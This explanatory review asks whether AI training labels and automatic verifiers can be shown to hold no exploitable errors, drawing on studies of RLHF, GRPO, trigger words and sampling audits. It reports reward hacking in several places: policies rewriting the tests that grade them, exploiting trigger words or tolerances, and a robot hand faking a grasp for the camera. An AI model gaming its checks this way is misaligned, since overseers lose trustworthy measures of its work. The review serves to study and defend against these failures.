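# Whether training labels can be known to contain no exploitable errors

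## Training labels and what makes an error in them exploitable

A training label is a judgement of an example or of an AI system's output, and training treats that judgement as correct. It may be a rating, a choice between two answers, or a pass or fail from a set of software tests. The labeller may be a person, an ordinary program or another AI model, and all of them make mistakes. A system trained hard enough on mistaken judgements can learn to produce the outputs that the labeller wrongly approves, so developers would like to know that their labels contain no mistakes that a system could exploit in this way. Whether they can know this depends partly on how labels shape a system's behaviour.

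### From label to behaviour

The simplest way to train a model on labels is imitation. A developer collects inputs paired with outputs that people have written or approved, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until it is likely to produce those outputs. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this passive learning with trial and error. If 2 per cent of the sums in a collection are wrong, a model that imitates it will learn some wrong sums. But the model doesn't try new outputs during training, so training cannot reveal further mistakes in the labeller's judgement. Imitation also needs somebody who can demonstrate the task, which is not always possible. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one.

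Their alternative was to have people judge behaviour instead of demonstrating it. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each a second or two long, and picks the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each clip a score that predicts those choices. If two clips score a and b, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is e^a / (e^a + e^b), so a one-point lead means a chance of about 73 per cent and a three-point lead about 95 per cent. The policy, which is the rule the system in training uses to turn inputs into outputs, then learns by trial and error to raise its predicted score. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. People saw less than 1 per cent of what the policies did, and the reward model scored the rest by extrapolation. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations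 of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes how the same steps became the central method for fine-tuning large language models.

Reinforcement learning against a verifier needs no human judge during training. A verifier is an automatic labeller that accepts or rejects an output, such as an answer checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, describes the usual loop. The policy writes several responses to one prompt, and the verifier compares each with an answer key, or runs it against tests, and returns a reward of 1 or 0. A common algorithm called GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Training makes responses with positive results more probable and those with negative results less probable.

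Suppose an arithmetic verifier accepts any answer within 0.01% of the correct one. The policy attempts a sum four times. The correct answer is 20,000, and it gives 20,000, 20,001, 19,000 and 25,000, which earn rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average reward of 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation, also 0.5, gives the attempts scores of +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training reinforces the wrong answer 20,001 as strongly as the correct one.

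Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested four answer checkers, one of which had this tolerance, on answers that were off by one. That checker accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more and rejected every one when it was below 10,000. The other three checkers rejected all the off-by-one answers.

### Random and systematic errors

To call a label wrong one needs something to hold it against. The true reward of an output is the score it would get if the label said exactly what the designers meant. For the sum above, 20,000 has a true reward of 1 and every other number has 0. A false positive is a bad output that the labeller approves, like 20,001. A false negative is a good output that the labeller rejects, perhaps over something as small as a full stop after the number. (Stray spaces and punctuation caused 93 per cent of the wrongful rejections that Xin counted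 for one widely used checker.)

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) divides errors differently, into random and systematic ones. Once the true reward is fixed, a random error does not depend on the question or the output, while a systematic error does. Suppose a checker flips one verdict in twenty at random. A right answer then earns 0.95 on average and any wrong answer earns 0.05, so a policy can earn more only by being right more often. The tolerance's errors are systematic. It always accepts 20,001 and always rejects 20,050, so a policy can learn where the cutoff is.

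Labels that are scores can be split in the same way. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) models the score from an AI judge, a language model that serves as labeller, as the sum of the true reward, a bias that depends on the output, and noise. In this account, reward hacking occurs when training raises the bias while the true reward stays the same or falls.

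Christiano and colleagues allowed for human error by assuming a 10 per cent chance that the person answers at random, so they would get even the most obvious comparison wrong one time in twenty. This is a fair model of lapses in attention, but it leaves out mistakes that recur whenever a clip looks a certain way.

### When an error becomes exploitable

Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive exploitable when the policy can produce its trigger, the feature that causes the wrong approval, often enough for training to reinforce it. This definition combines two requirements. First, the policy has to produce the trigger, because trial and error can reinforce only outputs the policy actually produces. Second, outputs with the trigger have to score higher than the legitimate outputs the policy can produce at that stage of training, because an algorithm like GRPO reinforces an output based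 on how its score compares with those of the policy's other attempts.

A policy may not exploit a labelling error if it rarely or never produces the output that the error rewards. Wang and colleagues planted a known bias in an AI judge in eight training runs. In two of them the policy never exploited the bias, probably because it so rarely produced the favoured feature, which was a phrase of blessing in one run and a particular layout in the other. Egashira and colleagues rigged a checker to approve anything that contained the word "python", and one model was unaffected because it never wrote the word.

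When the same trick worked only half the time, the policies they tested did not adopt it. This is consistent with the trick earning less reward than honest answers, which ended up right more than four times in five in that task. In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) let two small models rewrite the tests that graded their code. Both ended up rewriting the tests on hard problems, but one kept to honest solutions on easier problems, where those solutions earned more reward.

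In the arithmetic example, how much a policy gains from the checker's tolerance depends on how well it adds. Suppose a weak policy passes one long sum in five when it works through every digit, and nine in ten when it adds only the leading digits and fills in zeros. For large answers, the tolerance then gives the shortcut a much higher average score than full addition. A policy that adds without error gains nothing from the tolerance, since the exact answer also scores 1. Exploitability therefore depends on the policy as well as the labels. The same checker can be safe for one policy and exploitable for another, or safe early in a training run and exploitable later, once the policy produces a trigger for the first time.

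OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) gives the classic example, a robot trained to grasp objects. People judged its attempts on video and, as Dharna and colleagues point out, saw them from only one viewpoint. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The evaluators could not judge depth, so the same pose fooled them repeatedly. The pose also took much less skill than a real grasp and earned the same approval. The OpenAI team added thick white lines to the picture to make depth visible. Their allowance for random answers could not have revealed the evaluators' mistake, because it was not random.

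### Cases that strain the definition

If a rater means to click left but clicks right, the label is wrong, but no policy can cause the same error again because nothing in the clip caused it. The error is random, even if it is the only one in the collection. If a checker approves any answer containing one particular forty-digit string, its error is systematic, but no policy will find the string by trial and error. That error is therefore not exploitable, though it could become so if the string appeared in text the policy learned from.

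Wrong rejections are not exploitable either, because they give no reward, but they do shape behaviour. When Egashira and colleagues made a checker reject every correct answer written in English, one model learned to give its correct answers in Chinese, which nobody had asked for. A false negative can also raise the value of a false positive elsewhere by reducing the reward for honest work. Wu and Tang did something similar when they capped the number of correct solutions that could count towards each training step. The lower the cap, the sooner both models switched to rewriting the tests.

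Gupta and Joshi point out that when a model reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, a label that marks it correct is accurate if the designers want to certify the final answer, but a false positive if they want to certify valid reasoning. Such a false positive may not be exploitable, since two slips that cancel out in one sum will probably not cancel in the next. But a policy that skips the working and guesses from the form of the question might be right often enough for training to reinforce the guessing. The designers therefore have to specify what a set of labels is for before anyone can tell whether it contains exploitable errors.

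### Failures that correct labels do not prevent

Some well-known failures look like label errors but have a different cause. Researchers once trained a policy on a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, using the game's score as the reward. As Dharna and colleagues retell it, the boat found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, knocking over three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire and rammed other boats, but scored about 20 per cent more than human players. The game counted the points correctly, but the designers had rewarded points when they wanted the policy to win races.

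Anyone who rechecked the points for circling against the scoring rule would find them correct, though they are false positives in the loose sense that the designers wanted something else. Gupta and Joshi make the same distinction for AI judges that mark against written criteria, because a better judge removes errors of judging but does not fix a bad criterion. Whether the arithmetic tolerance is an error depends on the exercise. The designers may have intended it for measured quantities, but it is a mistake for sums of whole numbers.

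A policy can also learn the wrong lesson from correct labels. If every sum in training has an answer below 1,000, and the checker marks each one correctly, the policy may still learn a method that fails on longer numbers. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related failure, goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy acts as though it had a goal but earns little true reward. A developer could check every label in such a case and find no error. Knowing that labels contain no exploitable errors would therefore rule out failures caused by those errors, but not failures of this kind.

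### What it would mean to know

A proof is the strongest assurance a developer could have. For example, if a checker reads two whole numbers and accepts only when they are equal, a developer can prove from its code that only the number in the answer key will pass, whatever policy produces it. But the proof assumes that the key is right. Gupta and Joshi note the same gap in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The software certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem.

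A stand-in for the true reward is hackable if it prefers one policy to another that is in fact better. Joar Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that if the policies under consideration include every slight variation on some policy, an unhackable stand-in must either rank policies just as the true reward does or be trivial, for instance by ranking them all equal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates this theorem. For a finite list of policies, under a mild condition, unhackable stand-ins that differ from the true reward do exist. Hackability is broader than exploitability because it requires only that a bad preference exist, not that training would ever act on it. Still, a proof about imperfect labels will have to specify which policies it covers or which ones training can reach.

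A statistical bound is a weaker guarantee. Somebody rechecks a sample of labels and infers, with a stated confidence, that the error rate among all labels of that kind is below some figure. That figure is never zero. Xin found no wrongful rejections in 2,062 tests of one checker on unreduced fractions, and the 95 per cent interval still extended to 0.2 per cent. The bound also applies only to the kind of case sampled. The checker with the tolerance rejected all 1,081 off-by-one answers below 10,000, which by the same method puts its error rate there under about 0.4 per cent, but it accepted all 206 off-by-one answers of 10,000 or more.

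In engineering, as in ordinary life, people usually say they know something when they have reasonable grounds for believing it. For training labels, this means they understand why the labeller should be reliable, have looked hard for errors where it would be likely to fail, and have watched what the trained policy does. These grounds can be stronger or weaker and can turn out to be mistaken, and how strong they need to be depends on how much harm an error would do. After adding white lines to help evaluators judge depth, OpenAI's team had reasonable grounds to think that evaluators would stop mistaking a hand in front of an object for a grasp. The lines gave the team no new grounds for confidence about tricks that did not involve depth.

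## Why a low error rate does not show that labels are safe

People often trust a set of labels because the labeller's measured error rate is low, but that rate is much less useful for predicting harm when the errors are systematic. If every error were random, a low rate would be nearly enough, because theory and experiment both suggest that training can tolerate a lot of random error.

### How much random error training can absorb

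Suppose a verifier approves a wrong output with probability a and rejects a right one with probability b, whatever the output looks like. Rewards are 1 or 0, so a right output earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. The gap between them is

J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b.

Statisticians call this quantity Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect verifier, and 0.7 for one that approves 20 per cent of wrong outputs and rejects 10 per cent of right ones. Because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average, only this gap drives learning. Random errors therefore weaken the training signal by the factor J without changing its direction. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the strength of the signal again, but not its sign.)

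Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when training repeats this step many times. Let p be the probability that the policy answers a given question wrongly. In their simplest model, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Everything except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. When J is positive, p falls towards zero and the errors only slow it down: at J = 0.5, training needs roughly twice as many steps. When J is zero, the verifier approves right and wrong outputs equally often, as it would if it tossed a coin or approved everything, and the policy drifts. When J is negative, the verifier favours wrong outputs and p rises towards one.

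They tested this on Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, by randomly flipping the verdicts on its Python programs. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of the held-out problems at the first attempt. Training raised this to 20.8 per cent with correct verdicts, 18.6 per cent at J = 0.7 and 13.4 per cent at J = 0, but lowered it to 0.16 per cent at J = −0.1. The mix of errors also mattered a little. At J = 0.3, the model reached 16.0 per cent when the verifier rejected 70 per cent of right programs, and 14.6 per cent when it approved 70 per cent of wrong ones.

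These runs lasted only two passes through the problems, so they don't show that a policy with noisy rewards would eventually catch up. Rad and colleagues also switched off the commonly used KL penalty, which keeps a policy close to its starting point. In their equations, a policy trained with the penalty settles at a point that depends on J, and longer training does not close the gap.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found more striking tolerance in mathematics. When they reversed the rewards on 40 per cent of questions, which makes J only 0.2, Qwen-2.5-7B still improved from about 5 per cent to 72.02 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With correct rewards it reached 75.85 per cent. When they reversed 50 per cent, which makes J zero, training failed. But Gupta and Joshi note that Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size,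 collapsed when Lv's team reversed 30 per cent of the rewards, although J was then 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

Another experiment by Lv and colleagues makes the tolerance look less impressive. They rewarded the Qwen model for using stock phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. It still peaked at 70.21 per cent, before its reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to give an answer. If a reward that ignores the answer does nearly as well as a correct one, most of the gain must come from abilities the model already had, and a good final score is weak evidence of how well training copes with bad labels.

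How errors are distributed within a group of attempts at one problem also affects how much they harm training. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on short programming problems and sometimes reversed every verdict in a group, which changes the sign of every score in it. If an attempt's correct score is A and reversals happen with probability q, its expected score is (1 − q)A − qA = (1 − 2q)A, so at a 20 per cent rate the expected score is 60 per cent of the correct one. The trained models stayed within one point of the result without reversals at rates up to 20 per cent and within about two points at 30 per cent, though the confidence intervals allow larger losses. At 40 per cent, performance dropped sharply.

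When Plesner and colleagues reversed verdicts separately for each attempt, at a rate of 10 per cent, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.864. Reversing whole groups at the same rate lowered it only to 0.891. Separate reversals scramble the ranking within a group, though Lv and colleagues had expected them to have little effect. The comparison includes only two runs with separate reversals, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

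Rad's team and Plesner's team drew new errors each time. Plesner and colleagues point out that such noise does not represent the persistent blind spots of an ordinary checker. Partly for this reason, *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) rejects the claim that training is robust to wrong labels. Zhu and Kang also found that some of the supposedly wrong labels in an earlier study were correct. When they used a model's own wrong answers as the answer key, accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong labels grew. Gupta and Joshi give the average loss over five mathematics benchmarks as 1.5 points at 10 per cent wrong labels and 9.8 points at 100 per cent.

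### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira and colleagues built a task in which they could plant a systematic error and watch its effect. The policy adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can compute the right answer, so the researchers could track both the true and the faulty reward at every step. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, for 500 steps. Each step used 64 new questions with four attempts at each.

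They planted one fault at a time. Some faults flipped verdicts at random, and others rejected correct answers in a certain format or language. Two kinds of fault produced systematic false positives. One was a tolerance that approved any answer within a set percentage of the correct one, and the other was a rule that approved any output containing a chosen word. The table gives the percentage of new questions that each trained model answered correctly at the first attempt.

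| Fault in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Approves 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Approves answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Approves anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
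| Approves anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Egashira and colleagues call the mildest outcome "delay", in which the true reward lags behind that of a clean run but ends near it. Random errors caused delay, and so did systematic false negatives, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the verifier wrongly rejected. The term understates the effect on OLMo when the verifier rejected half of its correct answers, since the model was still 13.5 points behind after 500 steps.

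In a plateau, the true reward rises and then stops short. With the tolerance, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer by about step 50. All four attempts at a question then earned the same reward, so the algorithm had nothing to compare and learning stalled. The word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The policy opened with it and then did mostly sound arithmetic, but it earned no extra reward for getting the sum right.

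The word "python" caused collapse, in which the true reward falls. The policies started writing Python code rather than just adding the word to their usual working. They could not run the code and invented its output. In one example, the policy gave −33.054 as the answer to the sum above, but the correct answer is 79.637.

The J analysis cannot explain this. A verifier that never rejects a right answer has b = 0, so J = 1 − a, which is never negative. The analysis therefore predicts that, at worst, the policy learns nothing, yet "python" left both models far below where they started. The analysis assumes that every wrong output has the same chance of approval. Here, the verifier approved every wrong output that contained the word and no other wrong outputs. Early in training, honest arithmetic succeeded about one time in five, so writing code was the better way to earn reward.

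Egashira's team got the same three outcomes when they repeated the main experiments with three random seeds, with other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo. When they made the fault less reliable, so that "python" won approval only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower than normal but no longer collapsed completely.

### Why one trigger does more harm than another

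Egashira and colleagues explain the differences between trigger words by two quantities that a researcher with a correct verifier can measure before training. One is the trigger's initial frequency, the share of the untrained policy's outputs that contain it. The other is its conditional advantage, which describes whether outputs with the trigger tend to be right. To calculate it, the researcher scores every output by the true reward, standardises the scores within each group as GRPO does, and averages the standardised scores of the outputs that contain the trigger.

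Suppose a policy makes ten attempts at a sum and gets five right. The average true reward is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each right attempt has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. One phrase appears in four attempts, one right and three wrong. Its conditional advantage is (1 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = −0.5, so training with a correct verifier would make the phrase rarer.

If the verifier also approves anything that contains the phrase, eight attempts earn a reward of 1: the five right ones and the three wrong ones with the phrase. The average reward is 0.8 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so approved attempts score +0.5 and the other two score −2. The four attempts with the phrase now average +0.5, and the six without it average (4 × 0.5 − 2 × 2)/6, or about −0.33. Training will favour the phrase, along with the bad arithmetic that usually accompanies it. If three of the four attempts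 with the phrase had been right, its conditional advantage would have been +0.5. Training would still have favoured the phrase, but mostly together with good arithmetic.

The phrase's frequency matters because the fault has no effect on a group where the phrase never appears. In those groups the verifier is accurate, so training reinforces right answers. If the phrase tends to appear with wrong answers, this training makes the phrase even rarer, and the model may never learn to exploit the fault.

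To test the idea, Egashira and colleagues selected three-word phrases that appeared in 5 to 15 per cent of OLMo's initial outputs. They did about 60 training runs, each with a verifier that approved any output containing one chosen phrase.

| Phrase | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 0.72 |
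| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 0.02 |

"Let me verify" and "reason step by" have almost the same conditional advantage, but "reason step by" is about twice as common. If attempts were independent, about 22 per cent of groups of four would contain "let me verify" at the start of training, and 42 per cent would contain "reason step by". That difference was enough for the "let me verify" run to stay nearly normal while the "reason step by" run was ruined, with the policy ending up repeating the question's instructions over and over.

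A developer who measured both verifiers before training and chose the one with fewer errors would have chosen the one that destroyed the policy. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8 per cent of outputs, so at the start the faulty verifier can have approved no more than about one wrong answer in six. The other verifier approved half of all wrong answers at random, but OLMo still reached 87.4 per cent with it.

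Each phrase had only one run, and 18 of the runs hit a time limit before they finished. The frequencies also cover a narrow range, so they provide little evidence about a trigger that appears once in a million outputs, which a policy might first produce late in a long training run.

### Removing part of an error can make things worse

Removing some of a verifier's errors, while leaving everything else alone, can make it more harmful. Egashira and colleagues tested this by removing one side of the arithmetic tolerance. In some runs the new verifier approved wrong answers only if they were slightly too high, and in others only if they were slightly too low. Both versions approved only some of the wrong answers that the original approved, so their initial false-positive rates were lower. Yet both did more damage than the full tolerance, especially to OLMo.

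This is probably because a one-sided error pushes the policy in one direction. The correct answer is in the middle of the accepted range when a checker tolerates errors both ways, but if it tolerates only overestimates, the correct answer is at the bottom edge, and the policy can pass more reliably by overestimating. A developer who found that a checker was too lenient with underestimates, and fixed only that, could lower the error rate and end up with a worse policy.

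The policy's initial ability also matters. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had already learned to follow instructions and could get close to the right answer before this training began. When the checker accepted answers within a tolerance, the model's performance collapsed at every width tried except 0.01 per cent, the width in the checker that Xin tested. Even at that width, its performance plateaued.

A developer who cannot fix a faulty verifier could try to correct its effects by using a better one some of the time. Egashira and colleagues tested this by alternating the faulty verifier with a perfect one. Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten was enough to turn plateaus into delays. In the "python" case, training still collapsed, though somewhat more slowly, and preventing the collapse required the perfect verifier at every other step.

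Even then, in most cases the policy kept the trigger and combined it with correct working, which satisfied both verifiers. Once the faulty verifier approved everything, the training steps that used it provided no signal, and the policy improved only on steps that used the perfect verifier. The final accuracy looked good, but the policy had learned a habit that nobody intended. A word like "Certainly" at the start of an answer is harmless, but the same process could preserve a harmful habit.

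### How widely the pattern holds

Gupta and Joshi's review supports the view that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. In their account, the structure determines whether training slows, stalls or collapses, and the rate determines how severe that outcome is. They use this distinction to reconcile results that seem to conflict. Plesner's team called an imperfect verifier good enough because they studied random flips, while Zhu and Kang found noisy data destructive because their wrong labels followed the model's own mistakes.

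The review also covers faults that nobody planted. In one study, an AI judge gave too much weight to the opening words of an answer, and the resulting policy began 94 per cent of its outputs with "Thought Process:". In another, a program that checked logic puzzles tested only the predicted labels, and the policy's measured reward diverged from its true reward from about step 250.

Error rates still provide some information. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which judges that were at most 81 per cent accurate made a policy worse, while judges that were at least 92 per cent accurate improved it. Random error can also be harmful. In one set of experiments with a KL penalty and a fixed amount of training, it reduced performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points depending on the model, although an unusual training setting may have caused part of that loss.

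Gupta and Joshi warn that all this evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from Alibaba's Qwen family. Few policies had more than 32 billion parameters, most tasks were mathematical, and several central results come from a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. Nobody had yet studied how verifier errors affect the training of agents that carry out long tasks. Most of the error rates were measured on fixed sets of outputs, but a verifier's errors can shift as the policy changes.

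The reliance on Qwen is a particular problem because some Qwen models improve with almost any reward. One study in the review trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards and raised its MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. The same model could complete 54.6 per cent of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60 per cent of their text, which suggests it had seen them before. Researchers still disagree about the cause of the gains, but experiments on such a model can easily make training seem more tolerant of errors than it is.

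The theory also has a gap. The J analysis gives a formula for random errors, but Gupta and Joshi found no equivalent for errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Conditional advantage and initial frequency sort Egashira's examples quite well, but they do not give a threshold below which an error is safe.

### Systematic errors that did little harm

A systematic false positive does not always lead to a plateau or a collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) studies errors that occur naturally in MBPP, a widely used collection of short Python problems. Each problem has about three tests, which some wrong programs pass every time. An extended version, MBPP+, has about 105 per problem. Zhang trained the same model on the same 250 problems, once with the original tests and once with the additional ones, using five seeds for each. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons.

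The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but this hardly affected what the policy learned. On new problems, the policy trained with the additional tests scored only 0.20 points higher than the one trained with the original tests, and the upper limit on the gap was 0.75 points. Zhang then examined all 2,821 programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. About 48 per cent were wrong, so faults in the additional tests do not explain all the disagreements.

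The policy does not seem to have learned to seek these errors out. Wrongly approved programs were as common in the first few steps as later on, and the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of wrong program. The 55 wrong programs in the largest group were all different. This makes sense if each error is specific to one problem, because the policy then has no general trick to learn. A bug that three tests for sorting a list fail to catch would not earn approval on a problem about dates, whereas the answer "Python" earned approval on every question.

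Two other small models gave similar results on the main measurements. But all three had between 1 and 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps, and Zhang makes no claim beyond that scale. A more capable policy might find a trick that works against thin tests in general.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why unrelated errors can be harmless. It studies majority voting, in which the model answers a question several times and training treats the most common answer as correct. This method needs no answer key, but it produces a wrong label whenever most of the answers agree on a mistake. Training on these labels often recovers much of the gain from true labels, even though one would expect it to entrench the mistakes.

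Their explanation is that each training step adds up the changes computed from many questions and applies the total to one shared set of parameters. Suppose 64 questions in a batch have wrong labels, and each pushes the model off course by one unit. The sum of these pushes is 64 units long if they all point the same way, but only about √64, or 8 units, if they point in unrelated directions, because they largely cancel. The useful pushes from correct labels share a direction, so in a large batch they outweigh errors that don't.

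Wilson and colleagues tested this by comparing two kinds of error at the same rate. They measured how closely the training update from faulty labels matched the update from true labels, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. When they flipped 20 per cent of the labels at random, the estimate was 1.01, which is 1 within sampling error. When they flipped 20 per cent by a rule that rejected the longest right answers and approved the shortest wrong ones, the estimate was 0.29. At 31 per cent, the same rule gave −0.13, which means the update pointed slightly away from the one that true labels would produce.

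The value for majority voting was 0.997, so its errors behaved like random ones. In the first training batch of a somewhat larger model, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The update still raised the expected true reward on 82 per cent of them, because the other questions in the batch changed the model more than the wrong label did.

Training with majority voting produced a less accurate final policy than training with true labels, even though the updates matched at each step. After 20 steps, the most common of the model's 64 answers was right on 77.2 per cent of the MATH-500 problems when trained with majority voting and 84.5 per cent when trained with true labels, up from 74.7 per cent before training. The errors at successive steps also tended slightly in the same direction, so they built up a little faster than chance would predict. Wilson and colleagues trained only one model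 and did not analyse longer runs. They expect majority voting to fail where a model holds the same misconception across many questions, or where training returns to the same questions repeatedly. Gupta and Joshi describe a longer run with majority voting in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within about 260 steps, while the measured reward kept rising.

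## What checking a sample of labels can establish

Developers often test a set of labels by having someone recheck a random sample. Suppose an auditor compares 10,000 labels with the true reward and finds no mistakes. Auditors can be wrong too, sometimes in the same way as the labeller, but assume for now that this one is always right. The unchecked labels could still contain many errors, and the audit is evidence only about outputs like those in the sample.

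### The rule of three

Let p be the share of labels that are wrong. If the auditor picks each label at random and independently of the others, a single check has a chance of 1 − p of finding nothing wrong, and n checks have a chance of (1 − p)^n of all finding nothing wrong. To see which error rates a clean audit makes implausible, set this chance to 5 per cent and solve for p:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

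For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If the true error rate were above 3/n, the auditor would have had a more than 95 per cent chance of finding an error. The auditor cannot rule out lower rates with that confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators require the same calculation for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered.

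If an auditor checks 10,000 labels and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.0003, or three in 10,000, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a policy that produces 10,000 similar outputs would get at least one wrong label with probability 1 − (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, again about 95 per cent. But policies usually produce far more outputs than an auditor can check. Each of Egashira's arithmetic runs produced 128,000 outputs, of which about 38 would be wrongly labelled at this rate. In a run with 100 million outputs, about 30,000 would be.

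| Clean checks | Highest error rate left open | Errors this allows in 100 million outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300,000,000 | 0.000001% | 1 |

The auditor has to make three times as many checks as there are outputs to bring the last column down to one. Checking every label would take fewer checks. The auditor can do that for a fixed collection of examples that a model will imitate, but not in advance for a labeller that grades new outputs throughout training.

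The effect of 30,000 errors would depend on whether they are unrelated, and so largely cancel out, or share one trigger that training can reinforce. A developer cannot tell which is the case from finding no errors in a sample.

The calculation also assumes that the checks are independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of eight answers to each question, in which a checker's failures on the same question had a correlation of 0.53, though this may partly reflect how hard each question was. If an auditor's 10,000 checks consist of eight answers to each of 1,250 questions, with the same correlation, a standard correction divides the number of checks by 1 + 7 × 0.53. The checks are then equivalent to about 2,100 independent ones, and the highest rate they don't rule out rises from 0.03 to about 0.14 per cent.

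### The same problem in safety-critical software

Engineers met this problem decades ago, when they began using software to control aircraft and nuclear plants. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit would run for about 10 billion hours between failures on average. Testing one copy until it failed would take about 1.1 million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years.

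Repairing faults as they appear takes too long to reach the required reliability. Butler and Finelli used data on a program whose chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. For five other programs, this last step would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

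Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that successive repairs improve a program less and less, because faults that cause frequent failures show up early and the ones that remain are rarer. In their data from a command and control system, total testing time had reached 22 times the average time between failures by the 40th failure, and 70 times by the 130th.

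They also calculated that an observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and sees software run for a time t₀ without failing, should give it a probability of t₀/(t₀ + t) of running for a further time t without failing. By the same formula, an observer who checks 10,000 labels and finds no errors should give only even odds that the next 10,000 are all correct, and odds of about one in 10,000 that the next 100 million are. An observer who already has good reason to trust the labeller, such as having read the checker's code, can be much more confident, but most of that confidence comes from the earlier reason rather than from the audit.

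The comparison is too severe in one respect, because a flight computer must not fail even once, whereas one wrong label in 100 million will probably do nothing. Checks can also take little effort when a program does them. In a 2011 review of their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests practical, so doubt was shifting from the number of tests to the method of judging whether each result is right. They added that they had never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can establish.

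The comparison is also too generous about how representative a sample of labels can be. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test results predict reliability only if the test cases are statistically representative of actual use. This is difficult but possible for an aircraft, because the weather it meets does not depend on the bugs in its flight software. During training, however, the model's outputs shift towards those that exploit the labeller's errors.

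### Natural and induced distributions

Debate is a training method in which AI systems argue and a person answers the small questions that the argument comes down to. Hilton and Irving of the UK government's AI Security Institute consider the assumption that people answer at most a share ε of questions wrongly. That share is only meaningful relative to a distribution, which specifies how often each question comes up. The natural distribution might be the questions that people normally receive. The induced distribution is the questions that reach them once the debaters have learned to play well.

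The natural and induced distributions of questions can differ so much that a low error rate on one gives no assurance about the other. Suppose people answer 99.97 per cent of ordinary questions correctly. Trained debaters might still ask almost only the kinds of questions that people get wrong. Hilton and Irving point out that developers can always observe the induced distribution, because the trained systems produce it, but may not know the natural one.

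An auditor's limit on the error rate carries over, in a looser form, if training changes the outputs only a little. If no output becomes more than M times as common as it was when the auditor drew the sample, the error rate can grow at most M-fold, so the limit rises from 3/n to 3M/n. For example, if a developer generates 16 answers to each question and keeps the one with the highest score, no answer can become more than 16 times as common. After 10,000 checks that find no errors, the limit is 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.5 per cent.

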